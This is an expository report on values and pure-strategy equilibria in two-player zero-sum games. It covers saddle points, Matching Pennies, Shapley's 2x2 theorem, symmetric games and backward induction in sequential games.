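# Values and Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Infinite Two-Player Zero-Sum Games

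## The games and the terms used for them

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Chess and penalty kicks are examples. John von Neumann proved game theory's first major theorem in 1928, for games in which each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. Many later results concern players with infinitely many options, such as all the numbers in an interval. Whether these players need to randomise, or each has a single choice that works well even against a capable opponent, depends on the sets of options, the payoff, and what each player sees of the other's choice before choosing.

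### Strategy sets and payoffs

Player 1 chooses x from a set X and player 2 chooses y from a set Y. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount f(x,y), or receives money if f(x,y) is negative. Player 1 therefore wants f(x,y) to be large and player 2 wants it to be small. X and Y are the strategy sets, and f is the payoff function. E. B. Yanovskaya's *Two-person zero-sum game*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines a zero-sum game as the triple of X, Y and f. Game theorists call this description a game in strategic form (or normal form). Yanovskaya notes that the players have nothing to negotiate about, since any agreement that helped one would leave the other worse off by the same amount.

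Each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The choices need not happen at the same time, though most authors call them simultaneous. Holzman (2012) notes in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* that simultaneous moves are equivalent to successive moves in which the later player does not learn the earlier player's move.

The standard finite example is Matching Pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails; player 1 wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they differ.

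| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 |

For an infinite example, let each player choose a number between 0 and 1, endpoints included, so that X = Y = [0,1]. The lecture notes *Zero-sum games* (2025) work through the payoff

f(x,y) = 4xy − 2x − y + 3.

If player 1 picks 1 and player 2 picks 0, player 2 pays player 1 1 unit. If both pick 1, player 2 pays 4 units. A formula gives the payments because a table would need infinitely many rows and columns.

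### Pure and mixed strategies

A pure strategy is a single definite choice, such as heads or x = 1/4. In a game with several moves it is a complete plan, with an instruction for every situation in which the player might have to move. Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, calls these "master plans" for the entire game. A player can have many such plans even in a short game. In one of Holzman's examples, player 2 has three possible replies if player 1 plays a, and two if he plays b or c, so she has 3 × 2 = 6 pure strategies, although she never moves more than once. The two players' plans together determine the result, so even a long game like chess can be put in strategic form.

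A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Holzman illustrates this with a game in which player 1 picks a row of a table and player 2 picks a column. The payoffs to player 1 are 8 and 3 in the first row and 1 and 5 in the second. With a pure strategy, player 1 can guarantee at most 3, by picking the first row. If he tosses a fair coin to choose the row, he gets an average of 4.5 against the first column and 4 against the second, so he guarantees an average of at least 4, even if player 2 knows about the coin.

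When the players randomise, the natural payoff is the expected one, and the result is a new game, the mixed extension, whose strategies are the mixed strategies of the old game. Bao, Mordukhovich and Nam (2024) do the calculation for Matching Pennies in *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis*. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, heads earns player 1 an average of 2q − 1 and tails earns him 1 − 2q. His expected payoff is therefore

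p(2q − 1) + (1 − p)(1 − 2q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

This is a game on [0,1] × [0,1], like the infinite example above, and choosing p = 1/2 is a pure strategy in it. So whether a strategy is pure depends on which game we write down, and a theorem about pure strategies in infinite games may also be a theorem about mixed strategies in finite ones.

If the pure-strategy sets are infinite, one has to specify which probability distributions the players may use. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, allows those concentrated on at most countably many pure strategies. With wider classes of distributions, the expected payoff may not exist.

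### Supremum and infimum

Suppose that player 1 may choose any number x with 0 ≤ x < 1, and that player 2 pays him x whatever she does. Player 1 has no best choice, because a larger number is always available. His payoffs therefore have no maximum, but they have a supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds, which is 1. Similarly, the infimum is the largest number that no payoff falls below. The supremum and infimum of a finite set of payoffs are always its maximum and minimum, but in an infinite set they may be numbers that no choice achieves.

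Both come in when a player plans for the worst. Whatever player 2 does, a choice x secures player 1 at least the infimum of f(x,y) over all y, written inf_y f(x,y), and this number is the guarantee of x. Take f(x,y) = 4xy − 2x − y + 3 again and rewrite it as (4x − 1)y + 3 − 2x. For a fixed x this is a straight line in y, so player 2 does best at one of the endpoints:

- if x < 1/4 the line slopes down, she picks y = 1, and the guarantee is 2x + 2;
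- if x > 1/4 the line slopes up, she picks y = 0, and the guarantee is 3 − 2x;
- if x = 1/4 the line is flat and she pays 2.5 whatever she picks.

The guarantee rises to 2.5 at x = 1/4 and then falls, so sup_x inf_y f(x,y) = 2.5, and player 1 attains it by choosing x = 1/4.

In the course *Dynamics in Games*, Sorin (2021) describes this supremum of infima as the largest amount that player 1 can guarantee. This is exact when some x attains the supremum. Otherwise player 1 can guarantee every smaller amount but not the supremum itself, so for any ε > 0 he has a strategy that guarantees an amount within ε of it. A game has a value when the best guarantees of the two players are equal, and such a strategy is then called ε-optimal. In the game where player 2 pays x, the choice x = 0.99 is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01.

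### Complete and perfect information

Complete information and perfect information are often confused. The players have complete information when both know the rules of the game, including the strategy sets and the payoff function, and each knows that the other knows them. They have perfect information when they move one at a time and each sees every earlier move. Harsanyi (1967), whose *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* founded the modern treatment of players who are unsure of the rules, warned in a footnote against confusing the two. According to the lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, information is incomplete when players are uncertain about payoffs and imperfect when they are uncertain about previous actions.

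Bridge, Holzman's example, has complete information for players who have mastered the rules, but not perfect information, since nobody sees the other hands. The same is true of Matching Pennies, where both players know the payoff table but neither sees the other's coin. In *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024) draw Matching Pennies as a tree of successive moves. Either player can be placed first, provided that the second moves without knowing the first player's choice. Chess has both complete and perfect information.

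Li and colleagues remark that people often confuse perfect information with complete information. Subwiki's page *Perfect information*, for example, lists "complete information" as another name for it. Usage also varies among careful authors. Osborne's *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2002) puts Matching Pennies in a part headed "Games with Perfect Information", although its players choose without seeing each other's move. The part on imperfect information opens with Bayesian games, in which players may be unsure of one another's payoffs. Li and colleagues count complete information as a component of perfect information, while Harsanyi and Holzman treat the two as separate. This last difference doesn't matter here, because both players know X, Y and f throughout.

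Whether an infinite zero-sum game "with perfect information" has an equilibrium in pure strategies depends on what that phrase means. If it means only that both players know the payoff function, the answer is no in general. Even Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium, and a positive answer needs conditions on X, Y and f. If it means that each player sees the other's moves, the prospects are much better. Holzman notes that every finite zero-sum game with perfect information has a value in pure strategies. Infinite games also need conditions, but quite different ones from those in the first case. This report answers both versions below.

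### Convexity, compactness and semicontinuity

When players choose without seeing each other's choices, the conditions on X, Y and f come mostly from geometry and analysis. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The interval [0,1] is convex, but {0,1} is not, because it lacks the midpoint 1/2. A player who can show only heads or tails has a strategy set like {0,1}.

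A function g on a convex set is concave if

g(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ λg(a) + (1 − λ)g(b)

for all points a and b of the set and all weights λ between 0 and 1. Its graph never dips below the chord between two of its points; −x² is an example. With the inequality reversed the function is convex, like x². A payoff is concave in x if, for each fixed y, it is a concave function of x, and this gives player 1 a substitute for randomising. Suppose that he would like to toss a coin between a and b. If the payoff is concave in x, the definite choice halfway between them pays him at least as much as the coin toss does on average, whatever player 2 chooses. Convexity in y does the same service for player 2, who wants the payoff to be small. The payoff (x − y)² on [0,1] × [0,1] is convex in y but also convex in x, so it suits player 2 and fails player 1: against y = 1/2, both x = 0 and x = 1 pay him 1/4, and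 their midpoint pays him nothing.

A function of two variables is bilinear if it is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, as xy is. The expected payoff in the mixed extension of a finite game is bilinear in the players' lists of probabilities. The *Zero-sum games* notes also call 4xy − 2x − y + 3 bilinear, which is slightly inaccurate, because a linear function is zero at zero and this one equals 3 − y when x = 0. It is affine in each variable, meaning linear plus a constant. The difference matters little here, because affine functions, like linear ones, are both concave and convex.

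In finite-dimensional space, a set is compact exactly when it is bounded and closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its convergent sequences. The interval [0,1] is compact, but [0,1) is not closed and [0,∞) is not bounded. Some minimax theorems allow infinite-dimensional strategy sets, where a closed and bounded set need not be compact, so they require the general definition. A set is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets already cover it. An open set contains, along with each of its points, everything sufficiently near that point. The interval (0,1) is not compact because the intervals (1/2, 1), (1/3, 1), (1/4, 1) and so on together cover it, but any finite number of them leave out the points close to 0.

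An upper semicontinuous function can jump up at a limit point but not down, and a lower semicontinuous function can jump down but not up. Bao and colleagues define g as lower semicontinuous if the set of points where g(x) ≤ α is closed for every number α. For upper semicontinuity, the set where g(x) ≥ α must be closed instead. Let g(x) = x for 0 ≤ x < 1 and g(1) = 0. This function is not upper semicontinuous, because g(x) approaches 1 as x approaches 1 but g(1) is 0. The set where g(x) ≥ 1/2 is [1/2, 1), which is not closed. The supremum of g is 1, but no x attains it, even though [0,1] is compact. If g(1) = 2 instead, g is upper semicontinuous and has a maximum. An upper semicontinuous function on a nonempty compact set always attains its supremum, and a lower semicontinuous one attains its infimum. Since player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises, theorems usually assume upper semicontinuity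 in x and lower semicontinuity in y.

### Exchanging the supremum and the infimum

The most player 1 can hope to secure against the worst reply is sup_x inf_y f(x,y), and the lowest cap player 2 can hope to put on her payments is inf_y sup_x f(x,y). The first number never exceeds the second, because player 2 cannot enforce a cap below an amount that player 1 can secure. For f(x,y) = 4xy − 2x − y + 3 on the unit square, both are 2.5, and player 2 attains hers at y = 1/2. For f(x,y) = (x − y)² on the same square, player 1 can secure only 0, because player 2 can match any x exactly, while player 2's lowest cap is 1/4, at y = 1/2. Both games have the same convex, compact strategy sets and a continuous payoff, but they differ in the payoff's shape as a function of x.

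The mathematical question is therefore this: under what conditions on X, Y and f does

sup_x inf_y f(x,y) = inf_y sup_x f(x,y)

hold, and when do some x* in X and some y* in Y attain the outer supremum and the outer infimum? The equation alone gives the game a value. With attainment on both sides, x* and y* are optimal pure strategies and form an equilibrium, or saddle point, from which neither player gains by departing alone. One can have the equation without attainment. In the game where player 1 names a number below 1 and collects it, both sides equal 1, and he still has no optimal strategy.

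## Value, saddle point and equilibrium

### Lower and upper value

The two sides of the equation have names. The lower value of a game is the supremum of player 1's guarantees,

L = sup_x inf_y f(x,y).

A strategy y caps player 2's payment at sup_x f(x,y), the most that any x can earn against it. The upper value is the infimum of these caps,

U = inf_y sup_x f(x,y).

*Mathematical Foundations of Game Theory* (Laraki, Renault and Sorin, 2019) interprets L as what the game is worth to player 1 if he chooses x first and player 2 sees it before choosing y. U is what the game is worth to him if she chooses y first and he sees it before choosing x. Seeing the other player's choice can only help, so L should never exceed U.

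To prove this, take any x₀ in X and any y₀ in Y. Then

inf_y f(x₀,y) ≤ f(x₀,y₀) ≤ sup_x f(x,y₀).

So every guarantee of player 1 is at most every cap of player 2. The supremum of the guarantees is then at most each cap, and therefore at most the infimum of the caps, so L ≤ U. This argument works for any two sets and any payoff function. Calder (2025) remarks in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem* that the opposite inequality is much harder to prove and sometimes fails. The theorems in later sections are therefore all about U ≤ L.

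The difference U − L is the duality gap, and the game has a value when the gap is zero. To show that a game has a value, it is enough to find a strategy x that guarantees w and a strategy y that caps the payment at the same w. Then w ≤ L ≤ U ≤ w, so the value is w and both strategies are optimal. In the game with payoff 4xy − 2x − y + 3, the strategies x = 1/4 and y = 1/2 meet these conditions with w = 2.5.

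### Saddle points

A pair (x*, y*) is a saddle point if

f(x,y*) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x*,y) for all x in X and y in Y.

The left-hand inequality means that player 1 cannot gain by switching from x* while player 2 stays at y*, and the right-hand inequality means that player 2 cannot lower her payment by switching from y* while player 1 stays at x*. A saddle point of a zero-sum game is therefore the same as a pure-strategy (Nash) equilibrium.

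In a table of payoffs, a saddle point is an entry that is smallest in its row and largest in its column, ties allowed. The *Zero-sum games* notes give this example:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | −1 | 2 |

The smallest entries of the three rows are −2, 0 and −2, so L = 0. The largest entries of the three columns are 2, 0 and 2, so U = 0. The saddle point is the 0 in the middle of the table.

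A game has a saddle point if and only if L = U, some x* attains the outer supremum in L, and some y* attains the outer infimum in U.

Suppose first that (x*, y*) is a saddle point. Then

U ≤ sup_x f(x,y*) = f(x*,y*) = inf_y f(x*,y) ≤ L.

Since L ≤ U always holds, all these numbers are equal. So the game has value f(x*,y*), the guarantee of x* is L, and the cap of y* is U.

For the converse, let v be the common value, and let x* and y* attain the outer supremum and infimum. Then

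v = inf_y f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ sup_x f(x,y*) = v.

So f(x*,y*) = v, with f(x,y*) ≤ v for every x and f(x*,y) ≥ v for every y. By definition, (x*,y*) is a saddle point.

Calder proves the result for subsets of finite-dimensional space, but the proof uses no special properties of the sets. Afiouni, Černý and colleagues (2025), in *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games*, state the result for arbitrary sets and an arbitrary payoff, with player 1 as the minimiser. They use it to get an equilibrium from a minimax theorem in games where two commanders divide soldiers among battlefields.

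A game can have several saddle points, but they all give the same payoff, and the players can mix them up without harm. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both saddle points, then

f(x₂,y₁) ≤ f(x₁,y₁) ≤ f(x₁,y₂) ≤ f(x₂,y₂) ≤ f(x₂,y₁).

The first two inequalities hold because (x₁, y₁) is a saddle point, and the last two because (x₂, y₂) is one. The chain begins and ends with the same payoff, so all four payoffs are equal. By the theorem, x₁ and x₂ are optimal for player 1, and y₁ and y₂ for player 2, so (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are also saddle points.

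In a zero-sum game the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play, but in other games they may. Suppose that two friends want to meet and can each go to one of two cafés. Both going to the first café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, but if each friend follows a different equilibrium, they miss each other.

In a zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy always guarantees the equilibrium payoff, but in other games it may guarantee less. Sorin takes an example from Aumann and Maschler in which player 1's payoffs are 2 and 0 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row, and player 2's payoffs are not the negatives of his. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays each row with probability 1/2 and his expected payoff is 2/3. This strategy guarantees him only 1/2, because player 2 could switch to the right-hand column. Playing the top row with probability 1/3 would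 guarantee him 2/3, but it is not his equilibrium strategy.

A pair of strategies whose payoff equals the value need not be a saddle point. The game with payoff 4xy − 2x − y + 3 has value 2.5, and every x gives this payoff against y = 1/2. But if player 1 chooses x = 1, player 2 can reduce the payoff to 1 by switching to y = 0.

### A value without an equilibrium

The theorem requires both that L equal U and that strategies attain them, and the first condition can hold without the second. Suppose player 1 chooses a number x below 1 and receives x as his payoff. This game has value 1, but player 1 has no optimal strategy because a slightly larger x always gives him a higher payoff, so there is no equilibrium.

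Laraki and colleagues give a game in which only player 2 lacks an optimal strategy. Player 1 names an integer i ≥ 0, player 2 names an integer j ≥ 0, and player 2 pays 1/(i + j + 1). For any i, player 2 can make the payment as close to 0 as she likes by naming a large enough j, so L = 0. If she names j, she pays at most 1/(j + 1), which happens when i = 0. The infimum of these maximum payments is 0, so U = 0 as well. Every strategy of player 1 is optimal, but player 2 has no optimal strategy because she always pays a positive amount and could have paid less by naming a larger number.

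In such games the players can still get close to an equilibrium. Suppose the value is v and the strategies x and y are ε-optimal. Then the payoff f(x,y) is at least v − ε, and player 1 cannot get more than v + ε against y, so he gains at most 2ε by switching. Likewise, player 2 saves at most 2ε by switching. Sorin calls such a pair a 2ε-equilibrium.

Conversely, if neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone from the pair (x, y), then U ≤ f(x,y) + ε and L ≥ f(x,y) − ε, so the gap U − L is at most 2ε. A game in which such pairs exist for every ε > 0 therefore has a value. If the gap is positive, no such pair exists for any ε smaller than half the gap.

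### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads and −1 for tails, so that X = Y = {−1, 1} and the payoff is f(x,y) = xy. For either x, player 2 can win 1 by choosing y = −x, so both of player 1's guarantees are −1 and L = −1. For either y, player 1 can win 1 by choosing x = y, so both of player 2's caps are 1 and U = 1. The gap U − L is therefore 2.

Following the best replies also shows that there is no equilibrium. At (1, 1) player 2 loses and would switch to −1. At (1, −1) player 1 loses and would switch to −1. At (−1, −1) player 2 would switch back to 1, and at (−1, 1) player 1 would switch back to 1, which returns them to (1, 1). All four outcomes lie on this loop, so at each of them one player wants to switch. In a game's preference graph, each outcome is a point and arrows show which changes of strategy the players prefer. *Preference graphs* (2025) notes that the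 graph of Matching Pennies is a cycle of length four.

Calder uses the same payoff xy but lets player 2 choose any y in [−1, 1], while player 1 still has only −1 and 1. Each of his choices still guarantees him only −1, so L = −1. If she chooses y = 0, the payoff is 0 whatever he does, and against any other y he can get |y|, so U = 0. The gap between L and U falls from 2 to 1. If player 1 may also choose any number in [−1, 1], then (0, 0) is a saddle point with value 0. Letting both players choose any number between −1 and 1 has the same effect here as letting them randomise.

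The same reasoning applies to every two-by-two table. Let the payoffs be a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The game has no saddle point exactly when both entries on one diagonal (a and d, or b and c) are larger than both entries on the other.

If a and d are both larger than b and c, then there is no saddle point, because a and d are not the smallest in their rows and b and c are not the largest in their columns. Conversely, suppose there is no saddle point. Swapping the columns if necessary, we may assume that b ≤ a.

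- The entry b is smallest in its row, so it cannot be largest in its column, and d > b.
- Now d is largest in its column, so it cannot be smallest in its row, and c < d.
- Now c is smallest in its row, so it cannot be largest in its column, and a > c.
- If a equalled b, then a would be smallest in its row and largest in its column, so a > b.

Hence a and d both exceed b and c. The proof follows the same cycle as the best replies in Matching Pennies and depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their sizes. Holzman's table with rows 8, 3 and 1, 5 has no saddle point, since 8 and 5 both exceed 3 and 1. A table with rows 1, 0 and 0, t, which Laraki and colleagues discuss, has a saddle point for every t ≤ 0 and none for any t > 0. When t = 0.001, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 0.001, so a game can lack a pure equilibrium even when the gap between the two values is tiny.

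### Matching Pennies on the unit square

The failure in Matching Pennies can also occur when the players have more than two choices each, as in the game with payoff (x − y)² on [0,1] × [0,1]. Player 1 wants to be far from player 2, who wants to be close to him. As before, L = 0 because player 2 can match any x. If she chooses y, player 1 does best at the end of the interval further from y, and earns the larger of y² and (1 − y)². This is smallest at y = 1/2, so U = 1/4.

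Every x attains the outer supremum and y = 1/2 attains the outer infimum, so the only condition of the saddle-point theorem that fails is L = U. Best replies cycle again. If both players are at 0, player 1 moves to 1, player 2 follows, player 1 moves back to 0, and player 2 follows again. Restricted to the endpoints 0 and 1, the game is a version of Matching Pennies, with payoff 0 on one diagonal and 1 on the other.

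The payoff is convex in x as well as in y, so its curvature is wrong for player 1 only. If he tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1 instead of making a definite choice, he earns on average

(y² + (1 − y)²)/2 = (y − 1/2)² + 1/4,

which is at least 1/4 whatever player 2 does. So one player's randomising closes the gap, and player 2 can keep to the single choice 1/2. The *Zero-sum games* notes work through the mirror image, with payoff −(x − y)², where player 1 wants to be close and it is player 2 who has to randomise.

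### Shapley's theorem on 2×2 tables

The rule for 2×2 tables also helps with larger finite tables. Lloyd Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) proves that a finite table has a saddle point if every 2×2 table obtained by keeping two of its rows and two of its columns has one. So every finite game without a pure equilibrium contains two strategies for each player whose payoffs are ordered as in Matching Pennies.

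His proof is a counting argument. He starts from the game's mixed-strategy value, but the lower value L works equally well. Every row has an entry no larger than L, since otherwise that row would guarantee more than L.

1. For each column, count the entries larger than L. Let j be a column where this count is smallest, and suppose that the count is not zero.
2. Then column j has an entry larger than L in some row i. Row i also has an entry no larger than L, in some other column k.
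3. Column k has at least as many entries larger than L as column j does, and none of them is in row i. Column j has one of its own in row i, so it has fewer left for the other rows. Hence there is a row h where column k has an entry larger than L and column j does not.
4. In rows i and h and columns j and k, both entries on one diagonal are larger than L and both on the other are at most L. This 2×2 table has no saddle point, contrary to the assumption.

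So the smallest count is zero, and some column has no entry larger than L. Player 2 can choose that column and pay at most L, so U ≤ L. The table is finite, so the players attain both values and there is a saddle point.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three-by-three table above has a saddle point in the middle, but its four corners form a 2×2 table with 2 on one diagonal and −2 on the other, which has none. Shapley also showed that if every 2×2 table within a larger one has a saddle point, then some row's largest entry is no bigger than the smallest entry of another row, or some column's smallest entry is no smaller than the largest entry of another column. No player needs such a row or column, and the table still satisfies the condition after it is removed, so one can repeat the process until a single entry is left. The theorem therefore covers only games that the players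 could solve by discarding inferior strategies one at a time.

Larger tables can replace the 2×2 ones only if no row or column contains ties. Shapley's counterexample has the rows (1, 0, −1), (−2, 0, 2) and (2, −1, 3). Deleting any one column leaves a table with a saddle point, but the whole table has none, since its lower value is −1 and its upper value is 0. This is possible because the middle column contains two zeros.

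Later authors strengthened the theorem. According to *More on discrete convexity* (2023), every table larger than 2×2 without a saddle point has a row or column that can be deleted without creating a saddle point. Such a table can therefore be reduced to a 2×2 table, one row or column at a time, with no saddle point at any stage. *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) contains a related result about games whose players rank the outcomes as they would in some zero-sum game. If repeated deletion of dominated strategies does not solve such a game, then every surviving strategy belongs to a subgame that is at least a weak form of Matching Pennies.

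Shapley's theorem depends on the players having opposed interests. In the following game, each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's, and each player wants to maximize their own payoff. The payoffs follow a pattern in *More on discrete convexity*.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

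The game has no pure equilibrium, although every 2×2 game within it has one. In each row, player 2 prefers the cell that gives her 2, but player 1 gets 1 there and could get 2 by changing rows.

The theorem also depends on finiteness, because its proof relies on counting. In the game where player 1 chooses a number x below 1 and receives x, every 2×2 table formed from two strategies per player has a saddle point, in the row of the larger number, but the game has only a value and no equilibrium. If instead each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, every 2×2 table again has a saddle point, where each player names the larger of their two numbers, but the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1. So for infinite games Shapley's condition guarantees neither an equilibrium nor a value.

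### Symmetric games

For one class of games there is an exact test that works for infinite strategy sets too. A zero-sum game is symmetric if the players have the same strategy set and f(x,y) = −f(y,x), so that exchanging the players' choices reverses the payment. When both players choose the same strategy, the payoff must be 0. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
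|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Pure strategy equilibria in symmetric two-player zero-sum games*, showed that a symmetric game has a pure equilibrium exactly when some strategy is unbeatable. They call a symmetric game a generalised rock-paper-scissors game if every strategy y is beaten by some x, meaning f(x,y) > 0. These are therefore exactly the symmetric games without a pure equilibrium.

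The proof uses the fact that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. If y is unbeatable, then f(x,y) ≤ 0 and, by symmetry, f(y,x) ≥ 0 for every x. Since f(y,y) = 0, the pair (y, y) is a saddle point. Conversely, suppose that (x, y) is a saddle point. By symmetry (y, x) is one as well, so (y, y) is also a saddle point by interchangeability. Hence no strategy earns more than 0 against y.

Adding one strategy can therefore give a game a saddle point. If rock-paper-scissors has a fourth option that beats the other three, both players choose it, although the original cycle is still in the game. So a game with a saddle point can contain many smaller tables without one.

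A symmetric game has an equilibrium exactly when it has an unbeatable strategy. A finite symmetric game without an unbeatable strategy also has no value, because the upper value is the smallest of finitely many positive numbers and the lower value is its negative. An infinite one can still have a value. For example, suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both in [0,1), and player 2 pays player 1 x − y. Any choice loses to a larger one, so there is no equilibrium. But player 1 can guarantee at least x − 1 by choosing x, and player 2 can keep the payment to at most 1 − y by choosing y. Both bounds approach 0 as the choices approach 1, so the value is 0.

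Duersch and colleagues also found that a finite symmetric game has a pure equilibrium if its strategies can be ordered so that player 1's payoffs in each column rise to a single peak and then fall. The result fails without symmetry. Each column of Matching Pennies has only two entries, so it trivially has a single peak, yet the game has no pure equilibrium. Single peaks are not necessary for a pure equilibrium, since the four-strategy version of rock-paper-scissors has one even though no ordering of its strategies gives single peaks.

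A symmetric game with two strategies always has a pure equilibrium, because if one strategy beats the other, nothing beats it. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, but it isn't symmetric in this sense, because player 1 wins when the coins match and player 2 wins when they differ. Shapley counts it as symmetric in a wider sense, since exchanging the players and relabelling the sides of one player's coin gives the same game.

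One can also turn any zero-sum game into a symmetric one by von Neumann's method, which Duersch and colleagues describe. The two players play the game twice, once in each role, without seeing each other's choices. A strategy is a pair (x, y), where x is the choice made as player 1 and y the choice made as player 2. Against (x′, y′), it earns f(x,y′) − f(x′,y). The original game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the doubled game has an unbeatable pair.

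The doubled game of Matching Pennies has four strategies. The pair (1, 1) loses to (1, −1), which loses to (−1, −1), which loses to (−1, 1), which loses to (1, 1), while pairs opposite each other in this cycle draw. The game is a four-strategy version of rock-paper-scissors, and its cycle follows the same order as the cycle of best replies. For games that are not already symmetric, the test saves little work, because a pair (x, y) is unbeatable in the doubled game exactly when f(x′,y) ≤ f(x,y′) for all x′ and y′, which is the saddle point condition written as one inequality.

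## Games in which each player sees the other's moves

Suppose that player 1 chooses x first, and player 2 sees it before she chooses y. The sets X and Y and the payoff f(x,y) are unchanged, but player 2 can now make her choice depend on x. The game then has a value in pure strategies for any X, Y and f.

### Two moves

A pure strategy is a complete plan, so player 2 needs a reply to every x that player 1 might choose. Her strategies are therefore the functions r from X to Y, while player 1's are still the elements of X. If he plays x and she plays r, his payoff is f(x, r(x)). If X has m elements and Y has n, she has nᵐ strategies instead of n.

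The value of this game is L, the lower value of the simultaneous game. Assume that L is finite. When player 1 plays x, only r(x) affects the payoff, and r(x) can be any element of Y. Playing x therefore guarantees player 1 inf_y f(x,y), as in the simultaneous game, and the supremum of these guarantees over x is L.

Take any ε > 0. For each x, inf_y f(x,y) ≤ L, so some y satisfies f(x,y) ≤ L + ε. Let r(x) be such a y. By playing r, player 2 keeps the payoff at or below L + ε for every x. Since this holds for every ε > 0, the upper value of the sequential game is at most L, and the two values are equal.

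The proof needs no convexity, compactness or continuity. Player 2 has to pick a reply to every x, so the proof uses the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets at once.

If player 2 moves first and player 1 sees her choice, the same argument gives the value U. Player 1 therefore gains U − L by moving second instead of first, and player 2 saves the same amount by moving second. This difference is 1/4 for the payoff (x − y)² on the unit square and zero for 4xy − 2x − y + 3, where the order of moves does not affect the value.

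An equilibrium requires an optimal strategy for each player as well as a value. For player 1, this is an x whose guarantee is exactly L, and for player 2, it is a function r with f(x, r(x)) ≤ L for every x. If player 2 has no such function, then some x satisfies f(x,y) > L for every y. The guarantee of this x is at least L, so x is optimal for player 1. At least one player therefore always has an optimal strategy. This can fail in simultaneous games, such as the one on [0,1) with payoff x − y, where neither player has an optimal strategy. If player 2 sees x first in this game, she can copy it and hold the payoff to 0, which is the value.

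Both players have optimal strategies if X and Y are compact and f is upper semicontinuous in x and lower semicontinuous in y. Since Y is compact and f is lower semicontinuous in y, player 2 has a best reply to each x. The payoff that x guarantees player 1, inf_y f(x,y), is at least c exactly when f(x,y) ≥ c for every y. The set of such x is an intersection of closed sets, which is closed, so the guaranteed payoff is upper semicontinuous in x and has a maximum on the compact set X. This argument doesn't use convexity, so the game with payoff (x − y)² has a pure equilibrium when the players move in turn.

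Randomising does not help either player. Once player 2 has seen x, any average of the payments f(x,y) over y is at least inf_y f(x,y), and any average of these infima over x is at most their supremum. *Continuity of equilibria for two-person zero-sum games with noncompact action sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2017) proves this for two-move games in which the second player's available replies may depend on the first player's choice. The first player minimises in that paper, so the value is an infimum of suprema. It becomes sup_x inf_y f(x,y) when player 1 moves first and maximises.

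### Sequential Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, if player 1 shows his coin before player 2 chooses, she has 2² = 4 strategies: always play heads, always play tails, play the same side as player 1, or play the opposite side.

| | Always heads | Same side | Opposite side | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

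The smallest entry in each row is −1, and both entries in the column where player 2 plays the opposite side are −1, so the value is −1. Both entries in that column are saddle points. Heads against "always tails" also gives −1, but it is not a saddle point, because player 1 would switch to tails and win.

The first and last columns alone form the original Matching Pennies. Seeing player 1's coin gives player 2 two more strategies, one of which always wins. If player 2 had to show her coin first, the value would be 1. The table has a saddle point even though Fan's theorem requires the payoff to be concavelike in x, player 1's variable, and it is not.

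### Backward induction and Zermelo's theorem

Now let the players make N moves altogether, each seeing all the earlier ones, and let the payoff be bounded. Give every position a number, starting from the end:

- a position where play is over gets its payoff;
- a position where player 1 is to move gets the supremum of the numbers of the positions he can move to;
- a position where player 2 is to move gets the infimum.

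The number v at the start is the value of the game. Player 1 can secure v − ε by always picking a move that lowers the number by at most ε/N. Player 2's moves cannot lower it at all, so the final payoff is at least v − ε. Player 2 can keep the payoff to at most v + ε in the same way. If each position has only finitely many moves, the suprema and infima are maxima and minima, and both players have optimal pure strategies.

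This procedure is called backward induction. Etessami, in *Games of Perfect Information*, uses it to prove Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that every finite game with perfect information has a pure equilibrium, even if it has more than two players or leaves some moves to chance. When a move is left to chance, the position's number is the average of the numbers at the next positions, weighted by their probabilities.

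Chess is finite because of its rules on repetition and on moves without progress, and its payoffs are 1, 0 and −1. So either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. The theorem gives no practical way to find out which. Etessami notes that a tree 200 moves deep, with only five options at each move, would have about 5²⁰⁰ positions. Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, extend the three-way result from chess to all two-player games with alternating moves and finitely many stages.

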